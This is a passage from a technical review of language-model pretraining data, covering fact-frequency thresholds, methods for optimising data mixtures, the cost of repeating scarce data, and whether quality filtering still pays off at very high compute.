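Training for longer shows the model each fact more often, but it doesn't change the fact's share of the tokens or its value relative to web text. At low shares, the number of training steps needed to reach a given recall rose at least exponentially as the share fell. A larger model, by contrast, has capacity for rarer facts because it has already made the best improvements on web text and would gain less from the next one.

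This reasoning leads to a formula. If the loss on web text falls towards its minimum in proportion to M<sup>−α</sup> as the model's capacity M grows, then each further bit of capacity lowers it by an amount proportional to M<sup>−(α+1)</sup>. A fact is worth learning only if its frequency in the corpus exceeds that amount, so the threshold frequency is

$$f_{\text{thres}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}.$$

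Gu and colleagues measured α as 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. They measured an exponent of 1.152 in a test with biographies of different frequencies. With that exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare. They saw a broadly similar pattern in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how common each fact was.

The jumps are compatible with the smooth curves that Udandarao and colleagues found. A real corpus contains facts that vary in frequency and difficulty, and if each has its own threshold, average performance across them can still rise gradually.

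The theory also suggests a counterintuitive remedy: removing some of the facts. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies. Keeping a random half of them let each one appear twice as often within the same share of the corpus, and accuracy rose to 37%. With 62.5% kept, accuracy was near zero. A developer with a small model may therefore have to leave out some facts for the model to learn any.

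Shortening the facts avoids some of that sacrifice. The team summarised real Wikipedia biographies in short lines that gave only a name, a birth date and an occupation. They added enough of these lines to equal 30% of the original biographies' tokens, while keeping the two forms together at 10% of the corpus. The number of facts learned rose 20-fold.

### How few appearances can be enough

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, inserted biographies of 20,000 invented people into educational web text, totalling one billion tokens. Each person appeared between 1 and 256 times. Their models, with about 42 million parameters, rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% as the number of appearances increased from about 10 to 100.

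This seems to conflict with Gu and colleagues' finding that a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing after 3,000 appearances. Much of the difference probably comes from frequency. Those 3,000 appearances were spread over 512 billion tokens, or one in every 170 million, whereas a hundred appearances in a billion tokens is one in every 10 million. A statement such as "a model needs 100 examples" therefore means little unless it also gives the length of the training run and the size of the model.

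*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes a similar test with models of 360 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about invented facts rose steeply up to about 300 appearances and levelled off near 1,000. The paper also notes that studies that count names in real corpora can overstate how often a fact appeared, because a page may mention a person without stating the fact. This can make learning look slower than it is. Timing may matter too. *LMEnt* (2025), a study of a model with 1 billion parameters, confirms that models recall frequent facts better but finds that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns or forgets.

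Average loss is a poor guide to how well a model has learned rare facts. Lu and Zhang divided their invented people into nine equal groups, the rarest seen once and the most common 256 times, so the most common group supplied half of the appearances. Their main experiment compared ordinary 16-bit arithmetic with a 4-bit format that developers use to make training faster. In web text, the 4-bit models had a loss only about 2% higher but needed 1.52 times as many appearances to reach the same recall. Comparing two corpora by loss could likewise miss a difference in how well models learn rare facts.

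### Rare facts in current large models

The models in these experiments were tiny by current standards. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested 38 models, including several of the largest then available, by asking each for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored the references from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 of the models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

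$$\text{score} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic.

For a model with 40 billion parameters and a topic with 1,000 works, the formula gives a score of 0.19. Increasing the number of works to a million would raise the score to 0.49, while making the model ten times as large instead would raise it to 0.51. The number of works is only a rough stand-in for frequency in the training data, because new papers mostly add new facts rather than repeat old ones. The formula therefore probably understates the benefit of repeating a particular fact. It also leaves about 40% of the variation in scores unexplained.

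Even very large models score higher on topics with more works. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar effect for single papers, with almost verbatim recall of references to those cited more than 1,248 times.

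In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models on questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Among models with published sizes, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Newer models knew hardly more than older ones of the same size. Between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. Patel and Han measured large gains from better corpora on ordinary benchmarks, but Li's results show no comparable gain. One possible reason is that filters select for the common knowledge that those benchmarks test. Another, which Li proposes, is that better methods can compress skills but not arbitrary facts such as the year a small museum opened.

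A model can answer a question wrongly even when it has stored the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and asked it to continue the text or answer a question. They then asked about the fact without that context, in different wordings and in both directions, for example which venue hosted a band's first concert and which band played its first concert at that venue.

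GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without the context they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Rarity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. It could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages, compared with 63.3% from the least-viewed. When the model could write out intermediate steps before answering, this gap in recall shrank from 21 points to 12.5.

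The result fits the biography experiments, in which models stored facts but could not use them because the facts had appeared in only one form in training. But it applies to Wikipedia, which developers often include in their corpora on purpose and which other sites copy. On Li's most obscure tier, which includes computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations, the best models answered 22% to 28% of the questions correctly, and some of the correct answers were probably guesses.

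## How the proportions of different sources are set

A developer can rarely control how often one fact appears in a corpus, but can control how often the model trains on the source that contains it. If a mathematics collection goes from 2% to 4% of the training tokens, the model trains on everything in it twice as often and on everything else slightly less often.

### The problem

Let w<sub>i</sub> be the share of training tokens drawn from domain i. The shares cannot be negative and must sum to 1, so the possible mixtures of two domains lie on a line and those of three fill a triangle. The general name for this shape is a simplex. The developer also has to say what the model should be good at, for example by giving each domain's loss L<sub>i</sub> an importance v<sub>i</sub>. The problem is then

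$$\min_{w} \sum_i v_i \, L_i(\theta(w)), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1,$$

where θ(w) stands for the parameters that training on mixture w produces. Nobody can work out θ(w) without training a model, and a full-size run for every candidate mixture would take far too much compute. *MixMin* (2025) observes that the problem becomes convex as models grow, which means that a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum, but the search still needs a way to estimate the losses. Developers therefore either use a rule or experiment on small proxy models.

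### Rules set by hand

Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, survey the common rules. Proportional sampling gives each domain the share it has of the available text. Uniform sampling gives every domain the same share. Temperature sampling lies between the two. It raises each proportional share p<sub>i</sub> to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

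$$w_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Temperature sampling raises each source's share of the corpus to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A T of 1 leaves the shares unchanged, and a very high T makes them nearly equal. Developers of multilingual models use this rule to give languages with little text a larger share of training. In a corpus that is 99% English and 1% Welsh, Welsh gets 3.9% of the training tokens at T = 1.43, the value for mBERT. At T = 3.33, the value for mT5, it gets 20%, and the model goes through the Welsh text 25 times for each pass through the English. UniMax instead keeps the shares as equal as it can without repeating any source more than a fixed number of times.

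Such rules need no experiments, and in some studies uniform mixtures have matched optimised ones. But the rules don't account for how useful or how hard each domain is.

### Adjusting the shares during a small run

*DoReMi*, a method that Xie, Pham and colleagues published in 2023, finds the shares while a small model trains. The developer first trains a reference model on a default mixture. A proxy model of the same size then trains, and an algorithm keeps comparing the two models' losses on each domain. The amount by which the proxy lags behind the reference is the domain's excess loss e<sub>i</sub>, and the algorithm raises the shares of lagging domains:

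$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i \, e^{\eta e_i}}{\sum_j w_j \, e^{\eta e_j}},$$

where η sets the size of the change. If code and web pages start at 50% each, their excess losses are 0.3 and 0.1, and η is 1, code rises to 55%. The average of the shares over the whole run becomes the mixture for the large model. Subtracting the reference loss matters because some text, such as lists of serial numbers, is hard for any model to predict, and more of it would not help. The developers used a proxy with 280 million parameters to set the mixture for a model with 8 billion.

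DoGE, by Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2024), needs no reference model. It compares gradients, the directions in which changing the parameters would alter a loss fastest. If the gradient for code, for example, points roughly the same way as the gradients for the target domains, a training step on code also lowers the target losses, so DoGE raises the share of code. It lowers that share if the gradients point in opposite directions.

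Both methods need only one or two small runs. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that found weaknesses in the two methods' update rules. Many recent methods instead use more small runs, each with fixed shares.

### Predicting the best mixture from many small runs

In RegMix (2025), Liu, Zheng and colleagues trained 512 proxy models, each with 1 million parameters, on 1 billion tokens per model. Each proxy used a different random mixture of 17 sources from the Pile. The team then fitted a regression model to predict a proxy's loss from the share of each source in its mixture. These predictions take almost no compute, so the team could score a large pool of untested mixtures and average the best of them. The method only requires mixtures to rank in the same order for the proxies as for the large model, even if the losses differ.

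Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *REGMIX-D*, compared several methods of setting the mixture, using models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on 25 billion tokens of the Pile. Average accuracy on 13 tasks was 44.8% with the Pile's hand-set shares, 47.1% with DoReMi's and 47.4% with RegMix's. Their version of RegMix reached 48.4%. It changes the mixture five times during training, based on the proxy models' losses at different points in their own training.

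Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced the general-purpose regression model with a formula, the exponential mixing law:

$$L_i(w) = c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij} w_j\Big).$$

Here c<sub>i</sub> is the part of the loss that no mixture can remove, k<sub>i</sub> scales the rest, and a more negative t<sub>ij</sub> means text from domain j does more to lower the loss on domain i. Dai and Zheng also present an alternative formula from Shukor and colleagues, which divides 1 by a sum of powers of the shares.

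An invented example shows how the law leads to a mixture. A corpus consists of code, with share w, and web pages, with share 1 − w. Small runs suggest a code loss of 1.0 + e<sup>−8w</sup> and a web loss of 2.5 + e<sup>−2(1−w)</sup>, and both losses count equally. The best share is the one at which a little more code would help the code loss exactly as much as it would harm the web loss:

$$8e^{-8w} = 2e^{-2(1-w)}, \qquad w = \frac{2+\ln 4}{10} \approx 0.34.$$

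| Share of code | Code loss | Web loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.449 | 2.665 | 2.057 |
| 20% | 1.202 | 2.702 | 1.952 |
| 34% | 1.066 | 2.767 | 1.917 |
| 50% | 1.018 | 2.868 | 1.943 |

Any share of code between 30% and 40% gives an average loss within 0.005 of the lowest, so the developer does not need to set the share very precisely. The choice of target has a bigger effect. If the web loss counts nine times as much as the code loss, the best share of code drops to 12%.

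### How many runs, and how small

The Allen Institute for AI set the mixture for its Olmo 3 language models using Olmix, which fits the exponential law separately to each of 52 tasks. Because the shares sum to 1, the factor k<sub>i</sub> can be absorbed into the exponents, which leaves m + 1 unknowns per task for m domains. Fitting them takes at least m + 1 proxy runs, and Chen and colleagues found that about 3(m + 1) were enough in tests with 6 to 24 domains. By that rule, the 200 buckets of topic and quality that Held describes would need about 600 runs, and Marin's team did just over 1,000.

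They also tested how small a proxy can be by training proxies and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and comparing how the two ranked them. A rank correlation of 1 would mean identical order. Proxies with 30 million parameters reached about 0.90, but proxies with 1 million reached only 0.73. The team found from RegMix's code that its "1M" models are closer to 15 million parameters, so RegMix's success with them does not necessarily contradict this result. The smaller figure leaves out the embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary, and this may account for the difference.

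With a fitted formula f<sub>i</sub> for each of n tasks, Olmix solves

$$\min_w \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(w) + \lambda D_{\text{KL}}(w \,\|\, p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_j \le \frac{kN_j}{R}.$$

N<sub>j</sub> is the number of tokens available in domain j, R is the length of the final run, and k is the maximum number of times the model may see a domain, which the team set at 4. The D<sub>KL</sub> term penalises mixtures that differ greatly from the natural proportions p. Without this penalty, the chosen mixture had a better predicted score but a worse actual one, because a search for the lowest prediction also finds mixtures for which the formula is wrong.

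The proportions changed considerably as the team loosened the limit on repetition. The share of software text rose and the share of literature fell. Literature had partly been making up for a shortage of better text.

Developers keep adding and revising datasets. When they do, Olmix can keep the ratios among the unaffected domains and recalculate only the rest. Over five changes, ending with 64 domains, this took 74% fewer proxy runs than recalculating every ratio after each change and kept 95% of the gain. Models with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens did 11.6% better with reused ratios than with proportional shares. The best mixture found by reusing ratios matched the final performance of proportional shares in about a third of the training steps.

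### Mixing data as a classical experiment

The statistics of recipes covers the same problem. The taste of a fruit punch depends on the proportions of its juices, and more of one means less of the others. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, show that the match is exact: domains correspond to ingredients, proxy runs to test batches, and loss to the measured taste. They apply a model that the statistician Henry Scheffé published in 1958,

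$$L(w) = \sum_i \beta_i w_i + \sum_{i<j} \beta_{ij} w_i w_j,$$

in which a negative β<sub>ij</sub> means that domains i and j together give a lower loss than their separate effects would suggest.

When Mao and Du fitted this model to RegMix's 512 runs, it retained 63 pairs, of which 51 had negative coefficients. The four strongest pairs each combined the Pile's web text with scientific papers from arXiv, biomedical articles, court opinions or code. These specialised sources looked poor on their own, and Mao and Du conclude that much of their value comes from complementing web text.

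Diminishing returns could produce the same pattern. In the example above, code affects the web loss only by displacing web pages. Yet fitting Scheffé's model to the web loss at 0%, 50% and 100% code gives an interaction coefficient of about −0.8, because the first web pages lower the loss more than later ones. A negative coefficient is therefore weak evidence that two sources help each other.

Classical statistics also has methods for choosing which mixtures to test, and researchers have used similar methods to choose individual training examples. RegMix drew its mixtures at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces shares that sum to 1, and most of its runs contained small amounts of many sources. The most informative design that Mao and Du found gives most sources a share of 0, one half or 1. In a simulation, this design needed about 25% fewer runs than RegMix's to rank mixtures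 equally well. However, the simulated losses came from the fitted Scheffé model itself, so the saving in real training could differ.

*Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures* (2025) uses the most extreme mixtures possible, training each proxy on a single domain. It estimates the result of any mixture by averaging the proxies' predictions, weighted by each domain's share. Adding these estimates to the inputs of a linear regression raised the rank correlation between its predictions and real results from 0.65 to 0.95.

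Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026), in *LinMix*, tested extreme mixtures in real training runs. For one proxy, they put the domains in random order and filled each to its maximum share until the total reached 100%. For the next, they reversed the order. Almost every domain was therefore either at its maximum or absent, which made its effect easy to separate from the others. A linear formula with one coefficient per domain was then enough, and they built the final mixture by filling the domains with the highest coefficients first.

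With 24 topics as domains, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on LinMix's mixture scored 56.8% on HellaSwag, barely above the 56.3% from RegMix's. With 288 combinations of topic and format as domains, LinMix's mixture scored 61.5%, compared with 55.0% for the next-best method, Olmix. With so many domains, random mixtures that respect the cap on each domain's share all end up close to the natural proportions, so the proxy models trained on them differ too little to show which domains help.

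The winning mixtures can be strange. For HellaSwag, which tests everyday situations, the linear formula with 24 topics produced a corpus made up mainly of Health, Home & Hobbies, Food & Dining and Adult pages. This may suit that one test, but few developers would want to train a general model on it.

### What repetition costs

All methods that use proxies assume that a good mixture for a short run is also good for a long one. This assumption can fail just because a domain is small. Suppose a domain holds 10 billion tokens and makes up 20% of the mixture. A proxy run of 1 billion tokens uses 200 million tokens from the domain, or 2% of it. A full run of 1 trillion tokens needs 200 billion, so it repeats the whole domain 20 times. The proxy runs don't repeat the domain, so their results can't show how repetition affects the model.

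Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured the cost of repeating a whole corpus. Up to about four epochs were nearly as good as new text, the benefit then shrank, and it had run out by about 40. They model this by converting r passes over U different tokens into an equivalent amount of new text,

$$D_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + r_1\left(1-e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\right)\right],$$

where r<sub>1</sub> controls how quickly repetition loses its value. If r<sub>1</sub> is 15, for illustration, 4 passes are worth 3.7 passes over new text, 16 are worth 10.5, and 40 are worth only 14.9.

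Training on a mixture usually repeats only the scarce source. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied this in more than 2,000 training runs, with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. In the main experiments they mixed a limited amount of German with unlimited English and measured the loss on German. The best results came from repeating the German text up to 15 to 20 times. Their explanation is that the steady supply of new English text limits overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples and gets worse at predicting new ones.

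With 50 million tokens of German available, the best share of German in the training mix was 9.5% for the smallest model and 1.9% for one with 539 million parameters. The larger model trained on about five times as much text, so both shares amount to roughly 20 passes over the German. At 9.5%, the larger model would have repeated the German about 100 times.

The team then built a law that counts repeated text at its reduced value:

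$$L = E + \frac{A}{\left[(1-h)D + \tau D_{\text{eff}}\right]^{\alpha}} + \gamma h,$$

where h is the share of the scarce domain, D is the length of the run, τ is the value of a scarce token relative to an ordinary one, and the other letters are fitted constants. They tested it by asking how many training tokens a developer would waste by following its advice instead of using the best share. The median was 26%, compared with 88% for a law that ignores repetition. Even the better law is therefore far from exact.

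Adding lower-quality text can work better than repeating the best text. Sedova and colleagues compared the top 1% of a web corpus by classifier score, about 26 million tokens, with broader selections. After 30 billion training tokens, the top 10% gave a loss of 2.33 and the top 1% gave 2.80. In runs shorter than about 5 billion tokens, the top 5% was best.

### Matching the repetition in a small run

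In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) show that the best mixture for a short run can be far from the best for a full one. They mixed WikiText, a set of 117 million tokens from good Wikipedia articles, with web pages from FineWeb, and looked for the shares that gave the lowest loss on WikiText. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters trained on 3.7 billion tokens, the best mixture contained 85% web pages. For a run one sixteenth as long, the best mixture contained no web pages. Training on WikiText alone meant only two passes through it in the short run, but would mean 32 in the full run.

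The remedy is to shrink the datasets along with the run. If the proxy run uses 1/S of the tokens, the developer also keeps only 1/S of each dataset. With a run of T tokens, a share h and a dataset of n tokens, the number of passes stays the same:

$$\frac{(T/S)\,h}{n/S} = \frac{Th}{n}.$$

With this change, the same short run estimated the best share of web pages to within 10 percentage points. Otherwise, the team had to extrapolate from several runs of increasing length. Using three lengths cut the error to 5 points but required 44% as many tokens as the full run, compared with 6% for the matched short run.

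The method failed for a model with 30 million parameters. That model did best with about 24 passes, compared with about five for the two largest models, so its shrunken dataset contained too little text to learn from. The experiments also used the same size of model for the short and long runs, so they do not show that matching repetition makes a tiny proxy reliable for a large model. The difference between 24 passes and five suggests that it may not.

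Five passes is also well below the 15 to 20 that Sedova and colleagues found to be best. They trained for much longer, at about 100 tokens per parameter compared with about three for Zhou's largest model, and found that the best number of passes rises with the length of training.

### How the best mixture changes with model size

Even with unlimited text, a large model may need a different mixture from a small one. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* derives a law, CAMEL, from the idea that skills compete for a model's capacity:

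$$L(w, M) = C + \sum_i \frac{K_i}{\eta_i(w)^{\alpha_i} \, M^{\beta_i}}.$$

M is the size of the model, and η<sub>i</sub>(w) is the share of the training text that exercises skill i, summed over all domains. If every skill had the same β, a larger M would shrink all the terms equally and the best mixture would stay the same. Because the exponents differ, the best mixture changes with model size. In the fitted law, the best share of knowledge-rich text rises as models get larger, while the shares of mathematics and code fall. This agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding that larger models have room for rarer facts.

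High rank correlations between small and large models do not rule out such a shift. Researchers usually measure them over widely varied mixtures, many of them plainly bad. If the bad mixtures rank low at both model sizes, the correlation can be high even when the best mixture differs.

### Gains on larger models

CAMEL's developers fitted the law on models with at most 7 billion parameters, 150 million of them active for any one token, then tested it on a model with 55 billion parameters, 1.2 billion of them active. The experiment covered mid-training, a late stage of pretraining that favours high-quality text, and the mixtures combined English, Chinese, code, mathematics and knowledge. The average below covers seven benchmarks. MATH consists of competition problems.

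| How the mixture was chosen | Weighted average (%) | MMLU (%) | MATH (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, after trying many recipes on the large model | 49.6 | 57.3 | 32.5 | 35.4 |
| On small models, ignoring size | 51.4 | 56.9 | 33.6 | 45.0 |
| Exponential mixing law | 51.9 | 57.9 | 39.3 | 35.3 |
| Shukor and colleagues' law | 52.6 | 56.6 | 39.9 | 42.1 |
| CAMEL | 53.2 | 57.7 | 37.2 | 45.1 |

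Most of CAMEL's advantage over the hand-made mixture comes from code and mathematics, and the two score almost the same on MMLU. CAMEL leads the next-best law by 0.6 points overall, but on single benchmarks either law can lead by up to 3 points. These results therefore support optimising the mixture more strongly than they support any particular formula.

Gains can be larger when a developer optimises the mixture for one ability. Baniecki and colleagues trained models with 4 billion parameters on 80 billion tokens, using a separate mixture for each target. On MBPP, a test of short Python programs, LinMix's mixture scored 44.4%, compared with 30.4% for both RegMix and the natural proportions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 33.7%, compared with 29.4% for Olmix, 21.4% for the natural proportions and 13.5% for RegMix. An optimised mixture can therefore also do worse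 than the natural proportions, as RegMix's did on GSM8K, though each figure comes from a single training run.

There is less evidence from larger models. Olmo 3 includes a 32-billion-parameter model, but in *Olmix*, Chen and colleagues compared mixtures only on models with up to 1 billion parameters. The Marin project reused the mixture and much of the training schedule from its 8-billion-parameter model for a 32-billion-parameter one, and reports that this mostly worked. This was not a comparison with other mixtures, so a better one for the larger model may well exist.

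## Whether filtering raises the ceiling or only speeds up learning

Most comparisons of corpora give every model the same compute. If the model trained on filtered text scores higher, the filter may have raised the best score a model can reach, or it may only have helped the model learn faster. Developers with very large budgets need to know which, because an advantage that comes only from faster learning shrinks with further training.

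Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) argue in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that a developer with enough compute should not filter at all. The title refers to a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that simple methods that make better use of growing compute eventually outperform methods built on human knowledge.

### How far filtered text goes

DCLM's strict filter leaves about 3.8 trillion tokens of Common Crawl. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 1 trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens. Training on the filtered text four times, which does little harm, supplies only 15.2 trillion, and the repeated tokens are worth slightly less than new ones. At 600 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Mohri and colleagues take from DeepSeek V4, even a model with 100 billion parameters needs 60 trillion tokens.

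The size of the shortage depends on the corpus and the type of model. Su and colleagues' Nemotron-CC holds 6.3 trillion tokens, including 1.9 trillion that a language model rewrote from web pages, so four passes would supply about 25 trillion. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and researchers often apply the rule of 20 tokens per parameter only to the parameters that each token uses, called active parameters. A trillion-parameter model with 50 billion active parameters would then need 1 trillion tokens.

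### Filtered and unfiltered text at high compute

Mohri and colleagues define the value of a dataset D as the lowest loss that a model can reach with it at any size M and any number of training steps N:

$$L^*(D) = \min_{M,N} \, \ell(\mathcal{A}(D, M, N)),$$

where 𝒜 is the training procedure and ℓ the loss of the resulting model. They could not train on all of Common Crawl, so they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DCLM's pool of 240 trillion. They filtered the samples themselves, which kept the filtered and unfiltered datasets in their real proportions. The models had between 15 million and 7 billion parameters.

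Five filters went into the main comparison, on the smallest sample.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two very common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Documents without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Documents that a classifier rates as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
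| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass these three filters and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | What remains of RefinedWeb after deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

The researchers measured average loss on filtered web pages, educational pages and synthetic textbook-style writing. All three are cleaner than a raw crawl, so this test should have favoured models trained on filtered data.

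With little compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. Even after 100 billion training tokens, or about 150 passes, the model with 15 million parameters showed no sign that it would ever do better on the unfiltered sample than on those from the four looser filters. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered ones, and larger models reached that point sooner. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on unfiltered text.

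DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage because 14 million tokens is very little text for a large model. Another test therefore used 100 million tokens of it, about seven times its proper share. Large models trained for long enough still did better with the unfiltered sample.

### Adding junk on purpose

Mohri and colleagues next added junk to the sample. One version included strings of made-up words, each word three to eight random letters long, and another included further web pages with their words in random order. Both harmed the smallest model. The random strings had almost no effect on larger models, and the shuffled pages even helped them. After about 11 billion training tokens, the model with 330 million parameters had a lower loss with shuffled pages than without them, except when the shuffled pages amounted to eight times the original sample. In that case, the model's loss was still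 falling when training stopped at 100 billion tokens.

Shuffled text can help because it preserves which words occur together. A model can still learn from a scrambled version of "The capital of France is Paris" that France and Paris are connected. The benefit disappeared for the first token of a document, where there are no earlier words to indicate whether the text is scrambled. A larger model would not solve this problem, but the problem rarely matters in use.

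The junk biographies in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment did far more harm than random strings, probably because they looked just like the useful text and took up the model's capacity. Random strings are easy to recognise and contain little that a model can learn.

### The compute needed for all of Common Crawl

With more text, a model needs disproportionately more training before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. A model with 1 billion parameters did better when trained on unfiltered text than on RefinedWeb's selection after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion, or ten passes over 10 billion. The largest sample was 15 times the size of the smallest and took about 150 times as much training. On that largest sample, a model with 80 million parameters never did better with unfiltered text. Longer training could help it only up to a point, because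 the loss can start to rise again after 100 or more passes.

Mohri and colleagues estimated how much compute it would take for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text for the whole pool of 240 trillion tokens. They fitted two trends, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four passes over the data, and both gave about 10³⁰ FLOPs. They put the largest current pretraining runs near 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, so the crossover would need about 2,000 times as much compute. They also cite a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOPs by 2030.

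Although the two estimates agree on compute, they imply very different runs. With four passes through the pool, 10³⁰ FLOPs would train a model with roughly 170 trillion parameters. At 600 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 17 trillion parameters and go through the pool some 42 times. Both estimates extrapolate to a pool 24,000 times the size of the largest sample, and both use RefinedWeb's filter for comparison rather than a newer one, so 10³⁰ is a rough guide at best. It does suggest that filtering the full crawl will remain worthwhile for some years, and the team expects filters to stay important while compute is limited.

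The experiments used only dense models, which apply every parameter to every token, and did not include reweighting of data or training after pretraining. The full crawl also contains a higher proportion of duplicates than a small sample does, and newer crawls contain more AI-written text. Mohri and colleagues do not expect the duplicates to change their conclusion, but they leave open whether AI-written text would.

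### Why a large model can absorb bad text

The paper explains the tolerance for junk with the simplest possible neural network, which multiplies its input by a matrix of limited rank. The rank r is the number of independent patterns the network can represent. Suppose the data mixes several tasks, each with one pattern to learn, and the inputs show which task is which. The lowest possible error is then

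$$\sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho} \sigma_j^2 + \text{noise},$$

where ρ is the number of independent patterns in the data and σ<sub>j</sub><sup>2</sup> is the importance of the j-th, in descending order. In the simplest case, this importance is just the task's share of the data.

Suppose three tasks make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the training data, and the first is junk. A network of rank 1 uses all its capacity on the junk and learns neither useful task, so filtering would help it a lot. A network of rank 3 learns all three tasks, so the junk does no harm. Gu and colleagues observed the same competition for capacity with rare facts. The argument assumes unlimited data, so it can explain why junk becomes harmless but not why text that a filter discards should be useful.

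False statements are a different matter, because capacity does not help when the same input comes with conflicting answers. A model that often reads that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn the error. For this case, Mohri and colleagues treat a model's answer as a vote among similar training examples. If a share P of the votes is correct, a filter changes the loss on the correct answer by

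$$\log\left(P + (1-P)\,\frac{\text{share of wrong examples kept}}{\text{share of correct examples kept}}\right),$$

where a negative value is an improvement. If P is 90% and a filter keeps half of the correct examples and a tenth of the wrong ones, the loss falls by 0.08. A very strict filter that keeps 1% of the correct examples and 2% of the wrong ones raises it by 0.10. A filter therefore helps only if it can tell true from false, and it has little to gain where most of the text is already right.

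To find out how common false statements are, the team searched the crawl for pages relevant to MMLU questions and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported it and 0.14 contradicted it. In medical genetics, the figures were 2.80 and 0.23. Most pages did neither. The team chose subjects with rare keywords because relevant pages were easier to find, so the ratio of supporting to contradicting pages could be lower for popular misconceptions.

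### Advancement and acceleration

*Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the two possible benefits of curation. Curation brings advancement if it lowers the error that remains as the amount of training data grows without limit, and acceleration if the model reaches a given error with less data. The same curation policy can bring both benefits.

They prove that advancement is impossible when the training data already matches the target. Let ŵ<sub>k</sub> be the importance of domain k in the target and L<sub>k</sub> the loss on it. With unlimited data, training on the mixture ŵ finds the parameters θ*(ŵ) that minimise the target loss itself. For any other mixture w, training minimises something else, so

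$$\sum_k \hat{w}_k L_k(\theta^*(\hat{w})) \le \sum_k \hat{w}_k L_k(\theta^*(w)).$$

If the developer's uncurated data already has the proportions ŵ, no curation can improve on it in the long run. A similar argument applies to selecting individual documents. Both arguments assume that training finds the best possible parameters.

When the training data differs from the target, curation can improve the final result, but only if the available data allows it to correct the difference. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier whose training labels follow a slightly wrong rule, at an angle φ to the right one. Without filtering, its error rate settles at φ/π. Removing the examples whose labels contradict the right rule halves that final rate, from 33% to 17% when φ is 60 degrees.

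### Measuring the gap

Since curation takes effort, a developer would like to know in advance whether it can raise the ceiling. Wang and colleagues propose a test called the Δ-diagnostic, which needs one model trained on uncurated data. The idea is that this model should predict the target about as well as the text it trained on if the two match. Some text is harder to predict for any model, so the test subtracts the same difference for a reference model that did not train on that text. For a single target,

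$$\Delta = \left|(L_{\text{target}} - L_{\text{seen}})_{\text{uncurated}} - (L_{\text{target}} - L_{\text{seen}})_{\text{reference}}\right|.$$

If the losses are 3.2 and 2.9 for the first model and 3.0 and 2.9 for the reference, Δ is 0.2. With several domains, the test weights the losses by each domain's share and adds up the differences. The researchers treated Δ as evidence of a gap if it was more than three standard deviations above its average in runs where data and target match. They usually measured it halfway through training, but measuring it a tenth of the way through was enough. A value near zero is weaker evidence of a match, since two quite different kinds of text can have similar average losses.

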